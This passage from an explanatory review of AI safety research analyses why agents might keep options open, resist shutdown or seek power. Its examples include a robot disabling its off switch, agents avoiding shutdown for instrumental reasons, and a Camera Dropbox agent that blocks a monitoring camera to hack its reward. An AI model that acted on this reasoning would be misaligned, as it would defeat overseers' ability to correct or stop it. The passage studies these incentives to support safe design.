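A related objection, the problem of "fully updated deference", applies even before the agent becomes confident. Suppose the robot with μ = 1 and σ = 2 could learn U by itself, for example by watching people. Learning before it acts would still be worth 0.40, but the robot would no longer need the off switch to get this benefit, because it could disable the switch, learn what people want and then decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their model, which assumes that the human's decision is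 the robot's only source of information. An agent that expects to learn by other means can therefore have reason both to keep outcomes open and to resist being shut down. If some uncertainty remains after it has learned everything it can, that uncertainty is static, and the agent will maximise the average of the remaining goals.

One answer is that an agent that has learned people's goals correctly does not need correcting, which is true but makes safety depend on the learning process working. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) gives another answer, that an agent that cares about human preferences should treat a shutdown request as credible evidence that continuing risks a worse outcome. Such an agent may well want the request to succeed. This works only if the agent's model gives the request enough weight. Carey's faulty robot does not respond this way because, under its model, shutting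 down is never the best choice, so it can only treat the order as a human mistake.

### Becoming less certain when evidence conflicts

Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that an agent should return to a broader distribution over goals when its sources of evidence disagree. Suppose Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. A method that learns from what she says may assign a high probability to her wanting toast, while a method that learns from her choices may assign an equally high probability to her wanting cake. At least one method is wrong, but the agent doesn't know which.

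Standard ways of combining evidence can hide this conflict. If both sources give normally distributed estimates with a standard deviation of 1, and the agent treats their errors as independent, the combined estimate is halfway between them with a standard deviation of 0.71. That standard deviation is the same whether the sources agree perfectly or are far apart, so even when they conflict, the agent ends up more confident than it would be with either source alone.

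Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose a method called Multitask Inverse Reward Design, which starts with the behaviour that each source's reward function would produce. It mixes the two behaviours in random proportions and, for each mixture, finds a reward function that would explain it. The resulting distribution covers both original goals and compromises between them. They prove that, judged by the true goal, pursuing any reward function in this distribution does at least as well as pursuing the worse of the two original ones.

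How far the agent should broaden its distribution depends on what kind of mistake it suspects. In one test, one source strongly favoured cake, the other strongly favoured toast, and both slightly favoured pasta. Making the flour into dough kept cake and toast possible but ruled out pasta. The agent should have made dough if one of the sources was right about what to cook, but kept the flour if both strong preferences could be mistakes, since pasta might then have been the true goal. The basic method suits the first assumption and a variant that considers each part of the two reward functions separately suits the second, but no method could suit both.

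This reply also relies on the agent noticing a conflict. If both sources are wrong in the same way, they will agree, and the agent will confidently pursue the wrong goal. Carey argues that to avoid every such failure, an agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning about so many possibilities is intractable.

### Caution that does not depend on learning the goal

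Some recent methods make agents cautious without relying on the expectation that they will learn their goal. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studies an agent that can either do nothing, for a reward of 0, or act, for a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The agent acts to learn more only when its situation is similar enough to familiar ones to guarantee that a mistake would not be catastrophic. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that hands control to a trusted mentor when the reward it expects falls too low, and takes control back once it is confident again.

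In *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (Ganguly and Křetínský, 2026), an agent's caution depends on how much it still doesn't know about its environment. The agent plans for the worst case among the environments it considers plausible, and this set narrows as it learns. In the paper's worked example, the agent holds back until its confidence reaches a threshold, then takes the more efficient action. This uncertainty is about the environment rather than the goal, so the agent can become confident about its environment while its reward function is still wrong.

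These agents may leave the same options open as an agent that expects to learn its goal, but for a different reason. Plaut's agent would avoid a possible catastrophe even if it could never learn whether the danger was real. An agent that maximised its average reward under static uncertainty would take the risk whenever the average was high enough.

### Would any advanced agent keep options open?

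The broadest version of this view is that any sufficiently advanced intelligence facing deep uncertainty would preserve options, whatever its goal, because it could not predict which resources or abilities it would need. Some proponents add that it would interfere with people as little as possible, because people create new possibilities.

Deep uncertainty gives an agent reason to keep some options open, but only ones that might serve its goal. An agent that is certain it should produce as much steel as possible may keep several ore deposits available because it does not know which will be easiest to mine. That uncertainty gives it no reason to preserve the forest above them. A reason to keep its own options open is also not a reason to keep other people's options open, since the simplest way to keep a deposit available may be to stop anyone else from using it.

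The argument about people's usefulness is similarly limited. It requires the agent to expect that the new possibilities people create will help with its own goal, and that it could not get the same benefit more easily another way. Even then, the benefit has to outweigh what the agent loses by leaving people free to act.

Proponents also argue that an agent able to rewrite its own goal can't be sure what it will want later. But, as with an agent that expects someone else to replace its goal, this uncertainty matters only if the agent already cares about serving the later goal. Otherwise, it may prefer to prevent the change.

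## Whether an agent with a fixed, known goal also keeps options open

An agent may have reason to keep its options open even if its goal is settled. Money, tools and time help with almost any goal, and an agent that has shut down can't pursue any. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers deliberately counteract them. His examples include protecting oneself from harm and acquiring resources.

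*The superintelligent will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls a similar claim the instrumental convergence thesis: sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals (things they want for their own sake) will pursue similar intermediate goals, because those help them achieve their final ones. Bostrom paired it with the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If both are true, we could predict some of what an advanced agent will do without knowing what it ultimately wants. Researchers often include keeping options open among these predictions.

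### Measuring power

Turner and colleagues made part of this precise. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it for a state s and discount factor γ as

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward that an agent with reward function R can get from s onwards, and E averages over a range of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the total into an average per step, so that the value doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

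In the two-door example, suppose the agent stays in the room it enters and collects that room's reward at every step. From the hall it can choose the best of three rooms, so the hall's POWER is 3/4. From the passage behind the left door it can reach only room A, so the passage's POWER is 1/2. The 3/4 is E[max U], the first term of the option value formula, averaged over the goals an agent might have. It measures how useful the hall would be across those goals, whether or not a particular agent has any use for the choice.

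The lock matters because a farsighted agent gains or loses very little power by taking a step it can undo. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can step back and forth between two states, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01.

POWER assumes that an agent makes the best possible use of its position, which can be misleading. In an example from the paper, one junction leads to two outcomes that are easy to find. Another leads to one easy-to-find outcome and two that each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. The second junction has more POWER, but an agent that is still learning its environment can do more at the first. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a second version of the measure, based on the best behaviour the agent knows.

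### What "most reward functions" means

The theorem about open options relies on swapping rewards. If a reward function makes the left door best, A has the highest reward of the four rooms. Swapping the rewards of A and B gives B the highest reward, which makes the right door best. The swap turns different left-favouring functions into different right-favouring ones, so there are at least as many right-favouring functions as left-favouring ones. Some functions, such as those that make C the best room, favour the right door both before and after the swap.

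Suppose the rooms have rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 in some order, and the agent is so farsighted that it cares only about its long-run average reward. It goes left in the 6 of 24 possible arrangements that put the 0.9 in room A, and right in the other 18. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among all the rearrangements of a reward function. They use "most reward functions" to mean that the right door never loses such a vote, whichever reward function we start with. It can tie, for example if all the rooms have the same reward or if the discount factor is zero.

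Every rearrangement counts equally, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely than others to be the agent's actual goal. If we have the same beliefs about each of the four rooms, as in the original example, the fraction of rearrangements for which the agent goes right is also the probability that it goes right, which is 3/4.

The same reasoning applies to shutdown, which designers often model as a terminal state. In Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of possible endings. Most reward functions over the game's states therefore make it best in the long run not to die immediately, even though most of them don't resemble the game's real scoring system.

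A move that gives an agent more power can be the worse choice. Imagine three rooms in a row, X, Y and Z, with doors that open only in that direction. An agent can enter at X or go straight to Y, and can stay in any room it reaches. For a very farsighted agent, X has a POWER of 3/4, because all three rooms are still available, and Y has a POWER of 2/3. But X is the best room under only a third of goals. Under the rest, the agent goes straight to Y and gives up the chance to use X, because going through X would waste a step. Turner and colleagues use an environment with the same figures to prove that seeking power can be a detour for most goals.

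### The observer's uncertainty and the agent's

The 3/4 figure describes what an observer should believe about an agent with an unknown goal. Turner and colleagues call the distribution over reward functions "our prior beliefs about the agent's reward function". An agent that knows room A is best still goes left.

Turner and colleagues also write that their results do not depend on uncertainty, since they hold even when we know exactly which reward function the agent will pursue. They mean that we can start from a single, known reward function and count how many of its rearrangements favour each door. If we start from the one that gives A 0.9, B 0.7, C 0.5 and D 0.3, 18 of the 24 rearrangements favour the right door. The known function is among the 6 that favour the left door, so the agent goes left even though the theorem is correct about the whole set of rearrangements.

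We can tell the two cases apart by bricking up rooms C and D before the agent chooses a door. An agent that is certain it wants B still goes right, and would have given up nothing to keep the rooms open. An agent that expects to learn its goal in the hall loses the whole advantage of going there, because each door now leads to a single room worth 1/2 on average. It would have given up as much as 1/4 in expected value to keep the rooms open.

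So if we released many agents with random but settled goals, three-quarters of them would go right, and none would value having a choice in the hall. To predict how many agents will resist shutdown, we may not need to know whether they do so to keep their options open or because each wants one particular thing that it can get only by staying on. The reason matters a great deal, however, if we hope that an agent will preserve options it doesn't currently want.

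### When the goal is settled but the facts are not

An agent that is certain of its goal can still be unsure how to achieve it. The option value formula still applies, but the agent is unsure of each option's worth, U, because it doesn't know all the relevant facts about the world.

Suppose a traveller wants to catch a flight worth 100 to them. The bus to the airport is free but fails to turn up one day in ten. A taxi always gets there and costs 20. A traveller who has to commit the night before should choose the bus, which is worth 90 on average, over the taxi, which is worth 80. A traveller who carries taxi money and decides at the bus stop averages 98, getting 100 nine times out of ten and 80 the other time. Being able to decide at the stop is therefore worth 8. If a breakfast worth 25 would use up the 20 set aside for the taxi, the traveller should skip it, because the net gain of 5 is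 less than 8.

This traveller is certain about wanting to catch the flight. But if only snowstorms ever stop the bus, and they stop taxis too, carrying money for a taxi doesn't make the traveller any more likely to catch it.

The two doors work the same way for an agent whose only goal is to collect coins. Suppose it doesn't know how many coins each room holds, but believes each number is equally likely to be anything from zero to a maximum we can call 1. If it learns the numbers in the hall, the right door is worth 3/4 and the left door 1/2, the same as for an agent that is unsure of its goal, so nobody could tell from its choice of door which kind of uncertainty it had.

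Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* studies agents of this kind, which face chance events but are certain that their values will never change. He notes that free information never has negative value for such agents (Good's theorem). An agent with a fixed goal can therefore have reason to seek information and to keep open the options it might choose after learning more.

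### What a fixed goal leaves unprotected

An agent that knows its goal but is uncertain about facts has reason to preserve only what might serve that goal. An agent whose goal is to produce steel, for example, would keep ore deposits available but not the forest above them.

Suppose room D contains a family's photographs and certainly no coins. The hall is worth 2/3 to the coin collector with or without room D, because only B and C could contain coins. The collector would therefore destroy the photographs to gain a single coin. Now suppose an agent is 90% sure that its owner wants coins and 10% sure that the owner wants only the photographs, which would be worth 1. If the agent will learn in the hall which the owner wants, the right door is worth 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.7 with room D open and 0.6 with it closed. This agent should therefore give up to 0.1 to keep the photographs safe.

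Making the coin collector less certain about the world would protect the photographs only if it then thought they might help it collect coins. If it suspected that someone had hidden a coin among them, it would keep them until it had searched the room, after which it would have no use for them.

Random reward functions differ in a similar way from the ones that people design. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal agents will tend not to break a vase immediately, because doing so reduces the options available. A reward function that gives every state an independent random value will almost always value a room with an intact vase differently from the same room with a broken one, so the vase's condition matters to nearly every agent with such a goal. But if a designer rewards a robot only for crossing the room quickly, the vase's condition doesn't affect its reward, and the robot will break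 the vase if the shortest route goes through it. We therefore can't rely on a tendency among random goals to protect things that a designed goal leaves out.

### What random desires imply

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent, Sia, if her desires were sampled randomly from all possible desires. He assumes that we have no reason to expect her to prefer one outcome to another, and that how much she likes one outcome is no evidence of how much she likes the others. Under these assumptions, she is equally likely to prefer either act in any one-off choice between two.

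For a series of choices, however, Gallow concludes that random desires favour those that leave more choices later. In one of his examples, Sia can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. If there are five prizes, each equally likely to be her favourite, she takes the first only one time in five. Gallow reaches this conclusion both for agents that commit to a complete plan at the start and for agents that decide at each stage while anticipating what they will want to do later.

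Gallow denies that this amounts to a tendency to seek survival or resources. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Gallow lets her care about everything that happens, including how it came about, so surviving after three rounds is a different outcome from surviving after none. If her desires are random, she is more likely to play, because playing can lead to further choices.

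This example shows that an agent can stay alive without keeping its choices open, which a defender of open options can accept. The safe option ends the game, so Sia has no choices left after taking it. With shutdown, by contrast, an agent usually has to stay on to have any further choices. Gallow would still want to know the details of the decision before predicting what Sia will do. He notes, for example, that eliminating humanity might leave her with fewer choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on one another.

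Gallow also objects to inferring that an agent will pursue something from the fact that it would be useful. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might fail. Even when random desires favour an act, it may remain improbable. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to say either. Tarsney replies that a dangerous act does not have to be probable to be worrying. He considers a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would tend to seek power more than enough for concern.

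### Where more options predict behaviour

Tarsney describes a position by the set of lotteries it makes available, where a lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes that the agent could bring about. If one position offers every lottery that a second does, plus others, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first position. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the first position, because there it can get slightly more of whatever it wants. Gaining money, energy or computing power might come close to expanding an agent's options in every direction.

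Gallow objected that such results can be trivial. If "power" means the ability to achieve one's ends without giving anything up, it is useful only in the sense that free birthday candles are. Tarsney replies that his results also apply when gaining power has drawbacks. If more power would help an agent whatever its goal, the agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it.

Few real choices meet these conditions, because nearly every action rules out something that another would have allowed. Even the right-hand door rules out room A. To cover such cases, Tarsney compares sets of lotteries after relabelling the outcomes, as Turner and colleagues do when they swap A and B. The guarantee is then weaker, and the agent may be no more likely to choose the larger set than the smaller. In one example, an agent can accept a single lottery or choose between two others, but its decision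 depends only on whether it prefers the first outcome to the second. The extra lottery therefore makes no difference, and the agent is equally likely to choose either option.

Some positions can't be ranked at all without knowing more about the agent's goal. Suppose a machine will send an agent to one of four rooms at random, and the agent can adjust the machine in one of two ways. It can rule out one room, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others. Or it can favour one room, giving it a 1/2 chance and the others 1/6 each. The better adjustment depends on how many rooms the agent likes:

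| The agent's goal | Rule out one room | Favour one room |
|---|---|---|
| Three rooms worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One room worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An easily pleased agent wants to avoid the worst room, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best room. Tarsney uses this kind of case to prove that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict which of the two an agent with an unknown goal is more likely to choose.

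The problem matters less for an agent that could gain near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Such an agent could go to whichever room it liked, so it would have little reason to prefer either adjustment to the machine. Tarsney expects nearly absolute power to tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless they already have very good prospects or gaining it would require very large sacrifices. But if future AI agents live in a world of many competing powers, as people do now, seeking power will be risky and will rule out other things they might want, such as a quiet life. The thesis may then be of little use for predicting what they do.

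Gaining power in Tarsney's sense also doesn't have to reduce anyone else's power. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any topping another suggested, so each of them can bring about any outcome. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. Tarsney leaves open exactly when an agent would then benefit from disempowering others.

### From open options to catastrophe

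Even if most agents keep their options open, they might not be dangerous. Thorstad argues that the case for existential risk requires many agents to seek so much power that they would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. It isn't enough that power would be useful to them, or that they would sometimes seek it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

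He argues that the theorem of Turner and colleagues supports a different claim, that agents tend to avoid shutdown. This matters if an agent is already pursuing something catastrophic, because people may be unable to stop it. The theorem does not show that the agent would pursue such a thing. Turner and colleagues conjecture that farsighted agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they say they have not proved that superintelligent AI agents will seek power.

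Thorstad's second objection is that designers could easily get around the theorem. They could replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, which would give designers a simple way to make agents harmless. Someone could reply that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between sheep-counting states, but they would then have to give up the argument that agents avoid shutdown because it is only a single state.

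The option value formula supports the reply. If a thousand rooms have independent values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, they are worth almost 1 to an agent that can choose the best of them. If they all share one value drawn from the same range, they are worth 1/2, the same as a single room. Extra states add option value only if the agent's goal might distinguish between them. This undermines the simple count of states, as Thorstad says, but a narrower argument that agents have reason to avoid shutdown survives. Most goals that people would give an AI agent distinguish between many outcomes in the outside world, and an agent that has shut down can no longer affect which one occurs.

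Thorstad also doubts that we can learn anything about real agents by rearranging their reward functions. An agent acts on the goal it has, not on rearranged versions of it. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would describe someone who prefers to rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder as options would greatly increase the number of rearrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime.

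In setting out the theorem, Thorstad mostly treats the probabilities over reward functions as the agent's own, whereas Turner and colleagues present them as an observer's. On the second reading, the rearrangements matter to the extent that the observer can't rule them out. Suppose an observer is 90% sure that training has made an agent want room A, and otherwise considers its goal random. The observer should then put the chance that the agent turns right at 0.1 × 3/4, or 7.5%, compared with 75% for an agent the observer knows nothing about.

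Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which is information the theorem leaves out. They add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. Thorstad expects intelligent agents with reasonably good training to end up with values far better than a random rearrangement would give them. We can't tell who is right by counting reward functions, because the answer depends on which goals training produces.

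## How the planning horizon changes the value of an open option

Training also affects how far ahead an agent looks. Even an agent that is certain to learn its goal has no reason to keep an option open if the benefit would come after its planning horizon.

### Looking one step ahead

In the original two-door example, only the rooms gave reward, so a fully myopic agent was indifferent between the doors. Turner and colleagues consider the more general case where every state has a reward. At a discount factor of zero, the best policy is to move to whichever next state has the highest reward. If the rewards of the passage and the hall come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be higher. An observer who doesn't know the agent's goal should therefore expect it to go right half the time, however many rooms lie beyond the hall.

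The tendency to go right returns quickly as the discount factor γ rises. Suppose the passage, the hall and the four rooms each have an independent reward between 0 and 1, and the agent stays in whichever room it enters. The chance that going right is best is then:

| γ | Chance that the right door is best |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 67.5% |
| 0.9 | 74.9% |
| Approaching 1 | 75% |

The rooms are only one step beyond the doors, so even an agent with a fairly short horizon takes them into account.

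An agent with a short horizon may also seek different options from one with a long horizon. For example, an agent might have to choose between a lobby with ten rooms, all of which lead to the same locked cell, and a bare corridor that leads to a city. An agent that cares about only the next few steps will usually prefer the lobby, while a farsighted one will usually prefer the corridor. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, similarly distinguishes the short-term power that greedier agents may gather from the long-term power that farsighted ones may gather.

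### What an agent will pay to keep options open

Suppose the right-hand door charges a toll of 0.1. An agent that will learn its goal in the hall still expects 0.25 more from going right than from going left, but now this gain arrives T steps after it pays. The agent should pay only if

0.25γᵀ > 0.1

so γᵀ must be more than 0.4. The table shows the longest delay for which the toll is worth paying. The last column assumes that the agent stays in its room and collects the reward at every step from then on, which multiplies the gain by 1/(1 − γ). These are illustrative calculations, not measurements of real agents.

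| γ | One-off reward | Reward at every later step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 step | 2 steps |
| 0.9 | 8 steps | 30 steps |
| 0.99 | 91 steps | 549 steps |

*POMRL* (2022), a paper on planning with learned models, calls 1/(1 − γ) the effective planning horizon. For these three discount factors it is 2, 10 and 100 steps. Gains beyond this horizon can still affect the agent's choice. With γ = 0.9, the agent will pay the toll for a lasting gain 30 steps away. But at that discount factor each further step of delay removes a tenth of the remaining value, so even a much better option can be only a few steps further away and still be worth the toll. Doubling the one-off gain to 0.5 raises the longest worthwhile delay from 8 steps to 15.

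The last column applies better to shutdown, because shutdown usually deprives an agent of all its later reward. An agent may therefore have reason to avoid shutdown even if its horizon is too short for it to care about a single distant prize.

### When uncertainty grows with distance

So far, the gain from choosing later has not depended on how far away the choice is. But agents are often more uncertain about the distant future than about the near future, so they have more to learn by waiting when the choice is further away.

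Suppose an agent will choose between two outcomes that look equally good today. At every step, the gap between their values changes at random, with a standard deviation of σ, and the agent can see the change. After t steps, the gap has a standard deviation of σ√t. An agent that commits to one outcome now is as likely to end up with the worse one as with the better one. If it keeps both open until step t, it can take the better one, for an average gain of about 0.4σ√t. This is the normal-distribution formula from the off-switch game with a mean of zero. Discounting reduces the present value of the gain to

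0.4σ√t × γᵗ

The square root makes this value rise with distance at first, until discounting outweighs it. Again as an illustration:

| γ | Most valuable time to choose | Value at that time | Value of a choice at step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Step 1 | 0.20σ | Almost 0 |
| 0.9 | Step 5 | 0.53σ | 0.01σ |
| 0.99 | Step 50 | 1.71σ | 1.71σ |

An open option is most valuable when the agent will make the choice about halfway through its effective planning horizon. An agent with γ = 0.9 has an effective horizon of 10 steps, so it has most reason to protect choices it will make in about five steps, even though it will learn far more before a choice at step 50.

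If one outcome starts 2σ ahead of the other, the gap needs time to reverse. Keeping both open until step 1 is worth less than 0.01σ, because the agent will almost certainly still make the choice it would make today. At γ = 0.9, the option's peak value falls to 0.18σ and comes later, at step 10. An agent with a clear preference may therefore still have reason to keep the alternative open, but only if it looks far enough ahead for that preference to change.

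### When uncertainty looks like impatience

Uncertainty about the distant future can also make an agent respond less to it. In *Myopia and Discounting*, Gabaix and Laibson (2017) model a decision maker who cares about the future as much as the present but has trouble forecasting it. They compare this decision maker to a driver who swerves too late because he thinks an approaching pothole is small. Swerving late doesn't mean the driver didn't care about crashing a few moments later.

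In the model, the decision maker imagines an event t steps away and estimates its value with some random error. The error has an average of zero, but its variance grows in proportion to t. Because the estimate is unreliable, the decision maker combines it with the average value of similar events:

best guess = average + D(t) × (estimate − average)

D(t) = 1/(1 + at)

Here a is the variance of the error one step ahead, divided by the variance of the events' true values. If a = 0.1, the estimate gets a weight of 1/2 for an event 10 steps away and 1/10 for an event 90 steps away. If similar events are worth 1 on average, an event worth 11 will seem worth about 6 from 10 steps away and about 2 from 90. The decision maker seems to discount the future, despite being perfectly patient.

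This apparent impatience depends on how well the decision maker can forecast, whereas a fixed discount factor does not. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which monkeys discounted rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task but discounted them very little in a similar task that resembled foraging. In another experiment they cite, people who had an extra hour to think about how to divide work between now and later chose more patiently.

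These noisy forecasts can increase option value, because they leave more to learn. Suppose a decision maker with a = 0.1 faces a choice between two distant events with independent, normally distributed values. It can choose now using its forecasts, or wait until the events arrive and the errors have disappeared. The table gives the average value of each approach, in standard deviations above that of a typical event:

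| Distance of the events | Choosing now | Choosing on arrival | Option value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 10 steps | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| 90 steps | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.39 |

From 90 steps away, the two events look almost equally good to the decision maker. But it should still give up as much as 0.39 to postpone the choice if it expects its forecasts to improve, and nothing if it doesn't.

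When Gabaix and Laibson extend their model to many periods, they assume that the decision maker acts as if it will learn nothing new from later forecasts. They conclude that the decision maker would never pay to restrict its own future choices, because its problem is poor foresight rather than poor self-control. But because it doesn't expect to learn, it would accept a tiny payment to give up a choice that is really worth 0.39.

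Uncertainty about distant events therefore adds option value if the agent will resolve it before its final choice and takes this into account. If the agent has to choose while its forecasts are still noisy, the uncertainty only weakens its response to the stakes. We could distinguish a patient agent with poor forecasts from one that truly discounts the future by offering each a chance to postpone the choice. An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 would value postponing a choice between events 90 steps away at only 0.00003, even if it fully expected to resolve the uncertainty.

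Long plans can also be a problem for AI agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, because small errors in the model can add up. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reproduces a result by Jiang and colleagues, who found that such agents often do best when they plan with a smaller discount factor than the one their designers use to judge them. The best planning factor was intermediate, and it rose as the model became more accurate.

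A longer horizon gives the agent more ways to go wrong. When the discount factor γ is 0, errors in predicting where actions lead don't affect its behaviour, but at higher values they can make many different policies look best. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (2024) also finds that a short horizon can help, especially when the agent can't see the full state of its environment.

A designer who shortens the planning horizon to improve accuracy also changes which options the agent protects. Reducing γ from 0.99 to 0.9 may improve the agent's plans, but the longest delay at which the one-off gain justifies the toll falls from 91 steps to 8. The designer may still care about what happens at step 50, even though the agent now gives it almost no weight.

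### Discounting, deadlines and limited planning

Discounting reduces the value of a future gain, but never to zero. An agent with γ = 0.9 would pay the toll of 0.1 for a gain of 25 that is 40 steps away, because that gain is worth 0.37 to it now. A large enough gain well beyond the agent's effective planning horizon can therefore justify keeping an option open.

The end of an episode is a stricter limit. Developers often train agents in episodes that stop after a fixed number of steps. In a 50-step episode, an agent that doesn't discount gives a reward at step 50 the same weight as one at step 1, but gives no weight to anything after step 50. If the gain from going right arrives ten steps after the toll, the agent will pay the toll up to step 40 but not after, however large the gain. The agent can therefore keep options open early in an episode and close them near the end without regard for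 their later value.

A cutoff can also move forward with the agent, so that it always looks the same number of steps ahead. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) describe a version that values nearby rewards highly but gives no direct weight to rewards past the cutoff. They point out that later rewards can still affect the agent's behavior indirectly, because at the next step it will look one step further, and what it sees there may change what it does within its original horizon.

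An agent may also care about the distant future but be able to plan only a few steps ahead. It can still avoid dead ends if it has a good estimate of the value of the states beyond those steps. In front of the two doors, it doesn't need to simulate entering each room if it has learned that the hall is worth 3/4 and the passage 1/2.

Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this approach for agents that must avoid collisions. When an agent's intended action could lead to an unsafe state, a planner looks n steps ahead for a safe alternative. It chooses the sequence of actions that maximises

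R₀ + γR₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ

where Rᵢ is the reward at step i, and Q is the agent's learned estimate of all the reward from step n onwards. In one example, a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right. Both routes look equally good as far as the planner can see, but a puddle further along the right-hand route would slow the robot down. The robot goes left because Q reflects what lies beyond the planned steps.

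The planner also rejects any route through a state from which a backup controller, such as one that simply brakes, could not stop the robot safely. The robot therefore keeps the option of stopping at every step, however little reward it expects from using it. Across 13 test environments, the method earned 29% more reward than the next best method and overrode the agent's intended action 76% less often.

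A learned estimate, Q, lets an agent take account of outcomes further in the future, but it doesn't make the agent discount them any less. Q is itself a discounted total, so a distant dead end will hardly affect it if γ is small. Q can also be wrong about situations the agent has rarely met. Looking further ahead reduces the effect of these errors, because an error in Q after n steps is multiplied by γⁿ, but Banerjee and colleagues note that the computation grows exponentially with n.

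### What a short horizon gives up

Making an agent myopic would give it less reason to resist shutdown, but also less reason to avoid lasting damage.

Suppose a robot earns 1 for each step of work and has a discount factor of γ. Its operator will switch it off after the present step unless it spends that step disabling the switch, which earns nothing. Disabling the switch lets the robot work at every later step, which is worth γ/(1 − γ), while working now and then being switched off is worth 1. The robot therefore does better by disabling the switch if γ is above 0.5.

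Now suppose nobody intends to switch the robot off, but it can earn 2 in the present step by running its machine so hard that the machine breaks, after which the robot earns nothing. Looking after the machine is worth 1/(1 − γ), which is more than 2 if γ is above 0.5, the same threshold as in the off-switch case. A robot with a discount factor above 0.5 therefore protects the machine and disables the switch, while one with a lower discount factor does neither.

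In some cases an intermediate horizon would work. If disabling the switch took three steps, and the operator would otherwise shut the robot down after three steps of work, the robot would disable it only if γ were above 0.79. With any γ between 0.5 and 0.79, the robot would then look after the machine and have no reason to resist shutdown. But suppose the machine would run normally until it broke down ten steps after the robot strained it. The robot would then look after it only if γ were above about 0.835, and it would also disable the switch at those values, so no discount factor would give the designer both desired behaviours.

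Turner describes a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its designers made a mistake in its reward function. The designers can correct the function immediately, but the correction doesn't repair the equipment. Even with the corrected function, a myopic robot would be no more careful if the damage showed up only after its planning horizon.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of a recommender system. Clickbait attracts more engagement at first, but it makes users lose trust in the recommendations. A system that maximises only the next response will always choose clickbait, while one with a longer horizon will avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's motivations for exploring longer horizons.

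They find that shortening the horizon can reduce a system's influence over people by making some manipulative plans too long to carry out and others not worthwhile. But it can also keep the system from accounting for the long-term drawbacks of manipulation. They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people, and that myopic systems are also less capable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly warns that a naive form of myopic training could produce agents incapable of the long-term planning that many uses require.

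### Letting an overseer look ahead

Farquhar and colleagues try to separate foresight from the agent's interest in its own later reward. In their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), the agent maximises reward for the present step only. But this reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later:

π(s) = argmaxₐ [r_now(s, a) + r_approval(s, a)]

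If the overseer subtracted 5 from the robot's reward whenever it ran the machine hard, the robot would earn −3 for running it hard and 1 for running it gently, so it would take care of the machine without looking ahead. It would still have no reason to disable its off switch, because doing so would earn neither reward nor approval. The robot would therefore preserve an option that the overseer values, but not one that would only help it collect its own later reward.

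Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. One of their tests, Camera Dropbox, has a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for pushing a box into the hole and loses 0.01 at every step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the designers expect the agent to deliver one box. But the agent can block the camera with a box, which keeps the episode going and lets the agent deliver both.

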